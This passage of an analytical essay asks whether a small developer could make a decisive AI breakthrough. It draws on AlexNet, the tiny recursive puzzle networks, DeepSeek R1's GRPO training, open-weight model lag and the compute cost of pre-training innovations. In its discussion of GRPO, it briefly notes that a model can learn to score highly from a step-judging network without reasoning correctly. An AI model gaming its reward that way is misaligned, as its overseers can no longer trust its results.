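Records of how quickly AI has passed through the human range are more informative. If the step from an average person to Einstein is tiny, AI should cross it almost at once. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes a machine that matches an ordinary person on 1 January and Einstein on 2 January. Go programs took much longer. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old, and AlphaGo did not beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, until 2016. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from beating amateurs to beating the world champion.

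AI has progressed faster in mathematics. Language models struggled with primary-school word problems in 2021, and five years later AI was solving famous open problems. Even this took several generations of models and enormous spending, so it is evidence that AI can pass through the human range quickly, rather than that a single adjustment can take it through.

### Why evolution couldn't leave out a gear

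Yudkowsky's concession about the missing gear follows from the fact that all our ancestors had to survive and reproduce. A mutation tends to spread only if it helps an animal with the brain it already has. An ape with 99 parts of a mind that needed 100 to work would have used food to maintain the 99 and gained nothing. The last changes must therefore have improved a brain that was already useful. Yudkowsky suggested that they might have given the brain more control over its own thinking, or made its owner more curious. If the jump came from curiosity, he wouldn't expect AI to repeat it, since a developer can direct a system at any problem from the start.

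Engineers who copy a finished machine don't have this restriction. Someone copying a clock can cut the gears in any order, even leaving the crucial one until last. AI researchers are partly copyists. They took the idea of neural networks from the brain, and they train language models to imitate what people write. The brain's cortex also proves that a better learning method exists. Researchers may therefore have reproduced most of a mind in an order that evolution could never have followed.

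In practice, AI companies work under a restriction rather like evolution's, because each model has to attract customers or investors. A lone researcher doesn't need to sell anything and can work for years on a design that does nothing until it is complete. But while the machine does nothing, its builder can't tell how close it is to working. The person copying the clock can compare the copy with the original and see which gear is missing, but neuroscientists can't yet read the brain's design well enough for that comparison.

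The first animal with a useful mutation is the closest parallel in human evolution to a solo developer, and it gains very little. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of becoming established, and otherwise dies out by bad luck. Even one that succeeds would need roughly 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years, to spread through a breeding population of 10,000.

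Human ancestors could be that slow and still keep their advantage because chimpanzees couldn't copy them. Once the two lines had stopped interbreeding, a useful human gene couldn't pass to a chimpanzee. A small developer with an equally useful discovery would have no such protection from rivals.

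## Small teams ahead on a benchmark: AlexNet and the tiny puzzle solvers

In 2012 three people at the University of Toronto won the main contest in image recognition with AlexNet, a neural network that one of them had trained in his bedroom. A year later most of the competitors were using the same method. In 2025 two very small networks, one of them built by a single researcher, caused similar excitement by beating some of the largest language models at puzzles. These results looked much like AlexNet's when they came out, but only AlexNet has changed the whole field.

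### How a network trained at home won ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, began it in 2006 to cover every noun in English, and her team paid people online to label the pictures. From 2010, research teams competed each year on part of the collection, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could offer up to five labels for each new photograph, and its answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

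| Year | Winner | Photographs mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The scores up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest. The last two come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which gives a trained person's error rate as about 5%. The runner-up in 2012, a team from the University of Tokyo, mislabelled 26.2% of the images, slightly more than the previous year's winner.

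The Toronto team consisted of two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written fast code for training image networks on graphics chips (GPUs), which Nvidia made mainly for video games. He spent the next year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer at his parents' house.

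That computer had two GTX 580 graphics cards, which cost $500 each at release, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. A training run took five or six days. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates the run at 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. At about 7 × 10²³ operations per million dollars, the same run would now cost about ninety cents. A year of failed and half-successful runs must have taken many times more computation, but a small developer could still easily have afforded the whole project.

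### Old parts in a new combination

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides the same small pattern detectors across a whole picture. A detector that learns to find an edge in one corner can find edges anywhere, so the network needs far fewer parameters. Yann LeCun had used such networks to read handwritten numbers more than twenty years earlier. The training method, backpropagation, was just as old. It works back through the layers from the error in the network's answer to calculate how to change each parameter. Hinton and two other researchers had revived it in 1986.

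Other methods then outperformed neural networks for two decades. Neural networks needed large datasets and cheap computing power, and both came from outside AI research. The web filled with pictures, and in 2007 Nvidia released software that let people use its graphics chips (GPUs) for other work. Hsu credits AlexNet with first combining deep networks, big data and GPUs. But a Swiss group had already trained a convolutional network called DanNet on GPUs and won four image contests with it in 2011. Those contests used smaller datasets, and most vision researchers paid little attention.

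Two newer techniques made the large network practical. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and passes the total through a simple function, usually tanh, which flattens out when the total is large and so slows learning. AlexNet instead used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x) and keeps rising for positive totals. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that ReLUs learned six times as fast in a test on a smaller network, and that experiments with such large networks would not have been possible without them. The second technique, dropout, switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each step of training. This prevents neurons from relying on particular others and makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. Both ideas had come from Hinton's group.

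It is hard to pick out one of these as the last straw. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several smaller features separately. Spreading a larger network over two cards lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points, evening out the neurons' signals lowered it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring signals lowered it by 0.3. Together these come to less than 3 points, but a single network of this design had an error of 18.2%, 8 points better than Tokyo, and averaging five of them brought it down to 16.4%. Most of the gap came from training a deep network of that size at all, which required the photographs, the chips, the code and the ReLUs together.

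Combining them resembles a last straw, because it cost almost nothing and experts had good reasons to doubt it. But it had been possible for only about three years, since Li's team finished ImageNet in 2009. DanNet was already winning smaller contests, so another group would probably have tried it soon.

### A three-year jump and a one-year lead

In AI Impacts' survey, AlexNet was well short of a ten-year jump. The winning error rate had dropped by 2.4 points between the first two contests. At that pace, the next drop of 9.4 points would have taken about 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet came about three years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also estimates a jump of four years if the logarithm of the error rate was improving steadily, and six if its reciprocal was. Two earlier results were too few to show which curve was right. A jump of three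 to six years is still large for a contest that ran for eight years.

Their rivals caught up much faster than that. Twenty-four teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Nine of them beat AlexNet's 16.4%. Oxford's error rate fell from 27.0% to 15.2% in a year, and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. They didn't have to repeat Krizhevsky's year of adjustments, because the Toronto team had published its design and given away its code. A secretive developer would have done neither, but rivals who heard that a neural network had won by ten points would still have known which approach to try.

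Very small entrants could still do well then. The organisers list only one contributor for the 2013 winner, Clarifai, and one for a consultancy that scored 13.6%. A team of eight from Google won in 2014.

Companies saw the Toronto researchers more as potential hires than as a threat. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, offered Hinton $12 million, but he set up a three-person company and auctioned it instead, according to an extract from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* in Technology Times. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and the start-up DeepMind bid, and the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) announced the sale to Google that March. The buyers were paying mainly for rare skill. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told MIT Technology Review soon afterwards that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning.

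Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. Hinton told Hsu that Sutskever had thought they should do it, Krizhevsky had made it work, "and I got the Nobel Prize". None of the three gained a decisive advantage from AlexNet. It could label photographs, but it could not help its owners improve it or stop others from copying it. Anyone who wanted to go further with the method soon needed a large company's computers.

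### Two tiny networks and a set of puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program could learn a new rule from very few examples. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair showing the pattern before a change and the other showing it after. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

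In June 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a network with only 27 million parameters that scored 40.3% on the first set. Most of the team worked at Sapient Intelligence, a small company in Singapore. Their model, HRM, had a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, a design based on the brain. It was trained only on puzzles, with no text. Posts about it on X drew more than 4 million views. Four months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, working alone at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, beat it with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network about a quarter of the size.

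Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, compared the two with the large models of the time:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network trained on the puzzles | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high setting) | undisclosed | 34.5% | 3.0% |
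| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4 in a system built for the puzzles | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

The small networks beat several famous models, but not the best one. An ordinary network of HRM's size without its special features (third row) scored 21%, beating DeepSeek R1, which had about 25,000 times as many parameters. All three small networks were specialists trained on the worked examples from the very puzzles in the test, whereas the general-purpose language models were given those examples only when answering.

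Training TRM took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips, which costs less than $600 at two dollars an hour per chip. "Tiny" refers to its number of parameters, not the amount of computing. Assuming the same number of operations per dollar, TRM needed roughly 600 times as many operations as AlexNet because it used its few parameters over and over.

### Recursive refinement, step by step

TRM starts with a guess and revises it, whereas most networks produce an answer after passing the question through their layers once. It keeps three sets of numbers, which represent the puzzle (x), the current answer (y) and working notes (z).

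1. The network updates the notes z six times, each time using x, y and the latest z.
2. It then updates the answer y once, using only y and z.
3. It goes through the first two steps three times in all, which makes 21 passes through the network.
4. During training, a program compares y with the correct answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.
5. The whole process starts again from the improved y and z, up to 16 times.

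The network has only two layers, but running them 21 times in each of 16 rounds gives it the effect of 672 layers. The notes record how it reached its current answer, much as a language model's written reasoning does. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the notes, so that one set of numbers had to hold both the answer and the reasoning, accuracy on a set of very hard Sudokus fell from 87.4% to 71.9%.

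One of her changes closely resembles the "one wrong number" of the last-straw argument. To save memory, HRM's training traced errors back through only the last two of every six passes. Its designers justified this shortcut with a theorem that applies once the network's internal state has settled, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that it generally hadn't settled after so few passes. TRM solved 56.5% of the hard Sudokus with the same shortcut and 87.4% when she traced errors through a complete round of updates. A single researcher had found a mistake in a well-publicised design, and correcting it removed about 70% of the failures.

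That supports the first two conditions for a solo jump, at least in a narrow field, because a small missing piece existed and one person could find it cheaply. But the gain was much smaller on the ARC puzzles, where all her changes together added only about 4 points on the first set and 3 on the second. HRM's short time in the lead also shows how quickly someone else can take up a published idea.

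### Where HRM's score came from

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on two sets of puzzles that had never been online. According to the foundation's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32% on the first set and 2% on the second, in runs that cost $148.50 and $201. The foundation called the first score impressive for the model's size but didn't consider the second meaningful progress. Its researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time, a procedure called ablation, to see which mattered.

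The two brain-inspired modules contributed little. When the researchers replaced them with an ordinary transformer, the standard design behind language models, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of that difference.

The repeated revision mattered far more, although Wang and colleagues had said much less about it. A single revision added 13 points over none, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes gained more than 15 points even when it answered in one. An earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar loop and a similar way of deciding when to stop.

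Much of what remained came from training on the test tasks. HRM had trained on 960 tasks, including the 400 in the test, with their final answers withheld. Trained on only those 400, it still scored 31%, about 10 points lower. It also trained on up to a thousand altered copies of each task, with rotated grids or swapped colours, though ARC Prize found that 300 copies did nearly as well.

The ablation also revealed a more basic limit. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and a number that identifies the puzzle, not the worked examples. It must already have learned during training what to do for that number, so it can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. ARC Prize later described networks of this type as training their parameters to be a program for a particular task. They can be so small because they don't need to store anything about the rest of the world.

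The results are still real. The training never used the withheld answers, and *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) calls HRM, which scored 5% on ARC-AGI-2, the leading open-source approach of its time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that TRM won that year's first prize for a paper. But the results came mainly from a known kind of loop and a lot of training on the right puzzles, while people who saw the announcement could easily have concluded that a brain-like design had nearly matched human reasoning.

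### From puzzles to other tasks

Researchers have continued to study and modify these networks. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five designs and found that HRM and two ordinary looping transformers all got steadily closer to the right answer over 16 steps, while a plain transformer did not improve. This is consistent with ARC Prize's finding that the loop matters more than the hierarchy. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) keeps TRM's loop but changes the layers inside it, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) tries to simplify the design further.

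Wider use requires solving at least two problems. The network must be able to take in a new task when it answers, rather than a memorised task number. It must also handle questions with more than one good answer, because TRM always gives the same single answer to the same input. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggested extending it to generate varied answers, and *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) cites a workshop paper from the same year on generative models of this kind. Writing an essay or a program would be a much harder test than filling in a grid.

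Large general models have since overtaken the specialists on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Thirteen months earlier, TRM's 7.8% had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. On ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to explore an unfamiliar environment instead of studying worked examples, Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. TRM in its present form couldn't attempt that test, because it learns from pairs of questions and correct answers.

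### Does the method improve with more computing?

A better way to tell an AlexNet from a puzzle solver is to give the method more computing power and see whether it keeps improving, both on the original task and on others. AlexNet's makers had already seen their results improve as they made the network larger and trained it for longer, and they expected faster chips and more data to help further. On a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, their error rate was 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best published alternative. Hinton's students had also used neural networks successfully in speech recognition. Other researchers later used deep networks to play Go and to model language.

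In TRM's early results, however, doubling the number of layers while keeping the total computing about the same lowered accuracy on hard Sudokus from 87.4% to 79.5%. Adding more passes helped only up to a point, after which accuracy fell to about 84%. The version that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes, so Jolicoeur-Martineau had to use a different kind of layer for those. Wang and colleagues found that giving HRM more steps when answering helped with Sudoku but hardly at all with ARC puzzles.

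These experiments don't settle the matter, because larger networks tend to memorise when they have only about a thousand examples. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspected that small networks did best because there was too little data, though she had no theory to prove it. HRM came close to a perfect score on Sudoku when trained on 3.8 million puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau also lacked the resources to try even deeper recursion on harder problems. Someone with a large budget might yet find that recursive refinement improves steadily when a big network applies it to a wide range of data.

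A small developer can run a modest version of this test by training the same design at several sizes and plotting the results, though the full test is expensive. Krizhevsky could see the right trend working in his bedroom. The veteran vision researchers who heard him present the work in Florence in October 2012 weren't convinced, even by the contest result, but LeCun, who was also there, called it a turning point.

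The test also creates a dilemma for the last-straw theory. If a method stops improving at a small scale, its inventor can keep up with the labs, but the method has little value. If it keeps improving with scale, as some improvements to language models do, the people with the most computing power benefit most. AlexNet kept improving with scale, and its inventors were working for Google within six months of winning. A small developer could avoid the dilemma only with a method that reached general intelligence on cheap hardware before the labs could take advantage of their larger computers.

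## Reasoning models: a cheap last step on an expensive base

The closest recent match to a last straw is the step from chatbots to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI announced the first, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. In programming contests, o1 ranked above 89% of human competitors, compared with 11% for GPT-4o.

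In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good at mathematics as OpenAI's o1, and published the model and the method. DeepSeek spent about $300,000 on computing to teach R1 to reason, which a small developer could afford. But it started with a model that had cost millions to train.

### Marking answers against the group

DeepSeek started from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. It then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results instead of showing it examples to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure for the first version, R1-Zero:

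1. The training program picks a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task.
2. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
3. A simple checker compares each answer with the known solution, or runs the code on a set of tests. It ignores the reasoning.
4. The program scores each attempt against the average of its group.
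5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

An attempt's score is its mark minus the group's average mark, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. (DeepSeek also gave marks for laying out the answer correctly, which this example leaves out.)

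| Right attempts out of 16 | Score of each right attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success scores far above its group's average, so the model learns a lot from it. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will have at least one success in 81% of its groups, compared with only 1.6% for a model that solves it one time in a thousand. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves hard problems occasionally.

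DeepSeek had published this scoring rule, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), earlier in 2024. The usual alternative trains a second network, often as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory. Checking only the final answer was simpler and worked better than scoring each reasoning step, which DeepSeek also tried. Steps were hard to define and to judge, and a model can learn to get high scores from the network that judges them without reasoning correctly.

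### Eight days of training

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Each step used 512 attempts, for a total of about 5.3 million. The run took 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and *DeepSeek-R1* puts its cost at $202,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. R1-Zero's output was hard to read, and its reasoning sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 separately from the same base, adding examples of readable reasoning and good writing. This brought the total cost to $294,000, excluding salaries and the earlier experiments on smaller models.

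Nobody had shown R1-Zero how to check its work, but words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning during training. The word "wait" hardly appeared at first and became frequent after step 8,000. Some of that late increase may have come from DeepSeek doubling the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, when both accuracy and length jumped.

The base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, counting only the parameters in use, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the price assumed earlier, that would cost about $4.7 million, which is about 23 times the cost of the stage that taught the model to reason and nearly five times a small developer's whole budget. The estimate covers one successful run and excludes staff, data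 and earlier failures.

A small developer who had tested the same idea on a 7-billion-parameter model could reasonably have given up. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. Models with 32 billion parameters or more made the large gains.

Both the size of the base model and its earlier training mattered. DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. Someone with little money could therefore have found the effect, but only by starting with the right base model.

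### What the cheap copies reproduced

Within months, other groups repeated the method on models that anyone could download. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several of the results in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. SimpleRL-Zoo applied GRPO to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using two public collections of mathematics problems and rewarding only correct answers. Code-R1 used 12,000 programming problems and 832 training steps. Oat-Zero and DAPO produced models that were nearly 30% better than their base models on the first attempt. R1-V applied the idea to images, and the project's title advertised a cost of less than $3.

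By September 2025, most of the components for a reasoning stage were publicly available. *K2-Think* (2025) describes one built with the GRPO algorithm, a public software library, and a public set of nearly 92,000 checkable questions in six subjects.

These projects reproduced the most surprising part of DeepSeek's result, the rise in accuracy on mathematics and code, but not R1 itself. Each started with a model that a large company had paid to train, so the few dollars or few thousand dollars each project spent covered only the last step.

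Copying a finished reasoning model worked even better than repeating its training. DeepSeek collected 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and trained smaller models to imitate them, a technique called distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these AIME scores for a single attempt:

| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Imitating R1 | 55.5% |
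| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitating R1 | 72.6% |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 version | Reinforcement learning | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and examples | 79.8% |

The same 32-billion-parameter model improved far more from training on R1's written reasoning than from more than 10,000 steps of its own trial and error. Anyone who sells access to a reasoning model and shows its full reasoning gives rivals material to train on.

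### New ability, or better use of an old one?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it has. If the base model already has the abilities, a small developer can get a large gain cheaply by bringing them out, but the people who built the base model have determined how large that gain can be.

Yue and colleagues looked for that limit by giving each model many attempts and measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Increasing k can reverse a ranking. On a test of two problems, for example, the trained model might solve the first 90% of the time and the second never, while the base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base 11%. With 256 attempts, the trained model still solves only one problem, while the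 base almost certainly solves both.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in every set of mathematics problems they tried. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every AIME problem that their trained versions could.

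They also compared six training algorithms, and the choice hardly mattered. With all six, the trained model's first-attempt score remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. By contrast, a model trained by distillation to imitate R1 solved problems that its base could not.

The opposing case depends on how a model reaches the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k counts base models' correct answers even when the reasoning is faulty. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, training improved results at every number of attempts,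 and did so early on. They also argue mathematically that rewarding correct answers encourages sound reasoning, though a later paper is titled *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves to check whether the base models had merely guessed the answers. Among 25 school-level problems that a base model rarely solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On the AIME, five of the six clear cases were sound, but six cases are too few to settle the matter. Their programming results are stronger evidence, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the base models overtook the trained models there too. On present evidence, short training runs on small models mostly bring out abilities the models already have. Yue and colleagues left open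 whether much longer training would go beyond those abilities.

In practice, the distinction between creating an ability and making an existing one reliable can almost disappear, because errors compound over a long task. A base model that gets each step of a 30-step proof right half the time, independently, will complete the proof about once in a billion attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about 4% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but no one could have used it to find the proof. A last straw could therefore matter without adding a new ability, by making an existing one reliable enough to use.

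### Starting from someone else's base

For checkable work, reasoning training clearly meets the first condition for a decisive jump by a small developer, because the missing piece existed and its central rule fits on one line. But it was not the last piece needed for general intelligence. ARC Prize found that o1 scored only modestly on its puzzles, and OpenAI reported that people comparing answers did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for some writing tasks. DeepSeek had trouble extending the method to writing because no simple program can tell whether an essay is good.

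The second condition, cheap discovery, is harder to judge. DeepSeek's successful run was cheap, but the company had first tried several base models and at least one other way of scoring answers. OpenAI, which developed a reasoning model first, has not published what its search cost.

The third condition fails if a small developer has to build the base, but open-weight models remove that expense. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can download it and train it further. DeepSeek released V3 as an open-weight model in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated a combined score of 94.1 for V3 and 95.5 for GPT-4o. For a few weeks before R1 came out, an outsider with $200,000 could in principle have downloaded the base and made something like R1-Zero. GRPO was public, and o1 had shown that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason.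 Such a person would probably have lacked the skill to run 512 chips together and a reason to believe that such a simple recipe would work.

Under the last-straw theory, a small developer's most plausible route to a decisive jump today is to build on an open-weight model. The developer no longer has to match the labs' entire investment, but does have to find an addition that improves the model by more than its lag behind the best public model. If the best open model is three months behind, an addition worth six months of ordinary progress would put the developer ahead of every public model. The step to o1 shows that additions of this size can exist, at least in mathematics. A developer could instead look for improvements to pre-training, the stage that builds the base, but would have to pay for a new base to get their full benefit.

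A million dollars would buy 500,000 chip-hours at DeepSeek's assumed price, about five times what R1-Zero needed. But the best open models have become very hard to run. A Tom's Hardware article on a September 2026 Mozilla study, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, puts the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, at about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 chips. Even at two dollars an hour per chip, which is cheap for the newest ones, a million dollars would run that setup for less than eleven months, with nothing left for training. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 40 on a general index of ability, 23 points below the leader.

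Reasoning also makes every copy of a model more expensive to run, because each answer takes more tokens. On a set of competition problems, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's whole answers averaged 711.

### A lead of 130 days

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. But it also announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more training and more time to think. As with AlexNet, rivals who knew that the approach worked could try it without seeing the details.

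In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. It slightly beat o1 on the 2024 AIME, but o1 did better on the 2025 exam (80% against 75%) and on a test of factual knowledge (47% against 30%). The 130 days separate public releases, and OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer. DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics and may have needed little help from OpenAI's example.

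R1 alarmed investors far more than o1 had alarmed OpenAI's rivals. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that DeepSeek's app briefly passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's app store, and that Nvidia's share price fell by almost 20% within days. OpenAI had used its months-long lead to sell access to a better product, but had gained nothing close to a decisive advantage, even with far more computing power than a small developer could buy.

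Copying has stayed fast since then. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka placed 93 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi came out a month earlier. Epoch AI puts the average lag at three months on its own index, and Mozilla put it at 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can complete.

The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. It found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reported that Chinese developers might fall nine months behind as the United States restricted their access to rented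 chips and American labs made distillation harder.

Besides distillation, companies can catch up by buying training environments, which set tasks for models and check the results. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and the companies following them buy the same ones later at a steep discount.

All these figures describe large companies catching up with larger ones. A small developer who found the next such step would probably have a shorter lead, because the labs would start with a better base model. R1-Zero's training took eight days, and a lab that learned the method could immediately start the same kind of run on far more chips. Secrecy might delay this, but OpenAI also kept its method private, and a company with the right base model and its own version of the idea publicly matched OpenAI after only 130 days.

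## Thirty-six improvements behind modern language models

Anyone who builds on an open-weight model also inherits the method that produced it, which combines dozens of separate inventions. Since 2017, researchers have changed how language models process text, how training adjusts their parameters and how thousands of chips share the work. The last-straw theory would have strong support if a single improvement were both cheap to find and very valuable. Most of these inventions were cheap to find, but few were very valuable on their own, and those mainly helped people with large computers.

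### What the discoveries cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024. For each one, he read the paper that introduced it and added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded how many operations the researchers' hardware could perform each second.

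Developing an invention can take a lot of hardware but very few operations. For example, researchers testing a new way to divide a model among a hundred chips need all hundred, but only for a short run, because the method doesn't change the model's calculations. Developing nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations. The table gives five examples, with costs based on the earlier assumption that a million dollars buys 7 × 10²³ operations.

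| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Hardware, in H100 chips | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Processes all the words of a text at once | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 | $60 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads the memory that training needs over many chips | negligible | 50 | – |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Moves less data around inside each chip | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | $900 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size against the amount of training text | 1.05 × 10²³ | not known | $150,000 |
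| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85 × 10²³ | not known | $550,000 |

A small developer could pay for the published experiments behind any one of the 36 improvements, even multi-token prediction, which used the most operations. The experiments for all 36 used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of what DeepSeek used to train its base model once. Running them all would cost about $2.1 million.

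The real compute use was higher, because researchers rarely publish their failed attempts, and other groups often had to show that an idea still worked in larger models. But the inventors might have managed with less if they had needed to.

Outsiders made few of these discoveries, even though they could have afforded the computing. Barnett attributes 29 of the 36 to companies and seven to universities. Only two of the papers had a single author, and both authors worked in industry.

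The experiments are also getting more expensive. Among those that used a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4). The computing that chips delivered per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost still nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median experiment in 2028 will need 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $1.4 million at today's prices.

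### What a cap on compute would prevent

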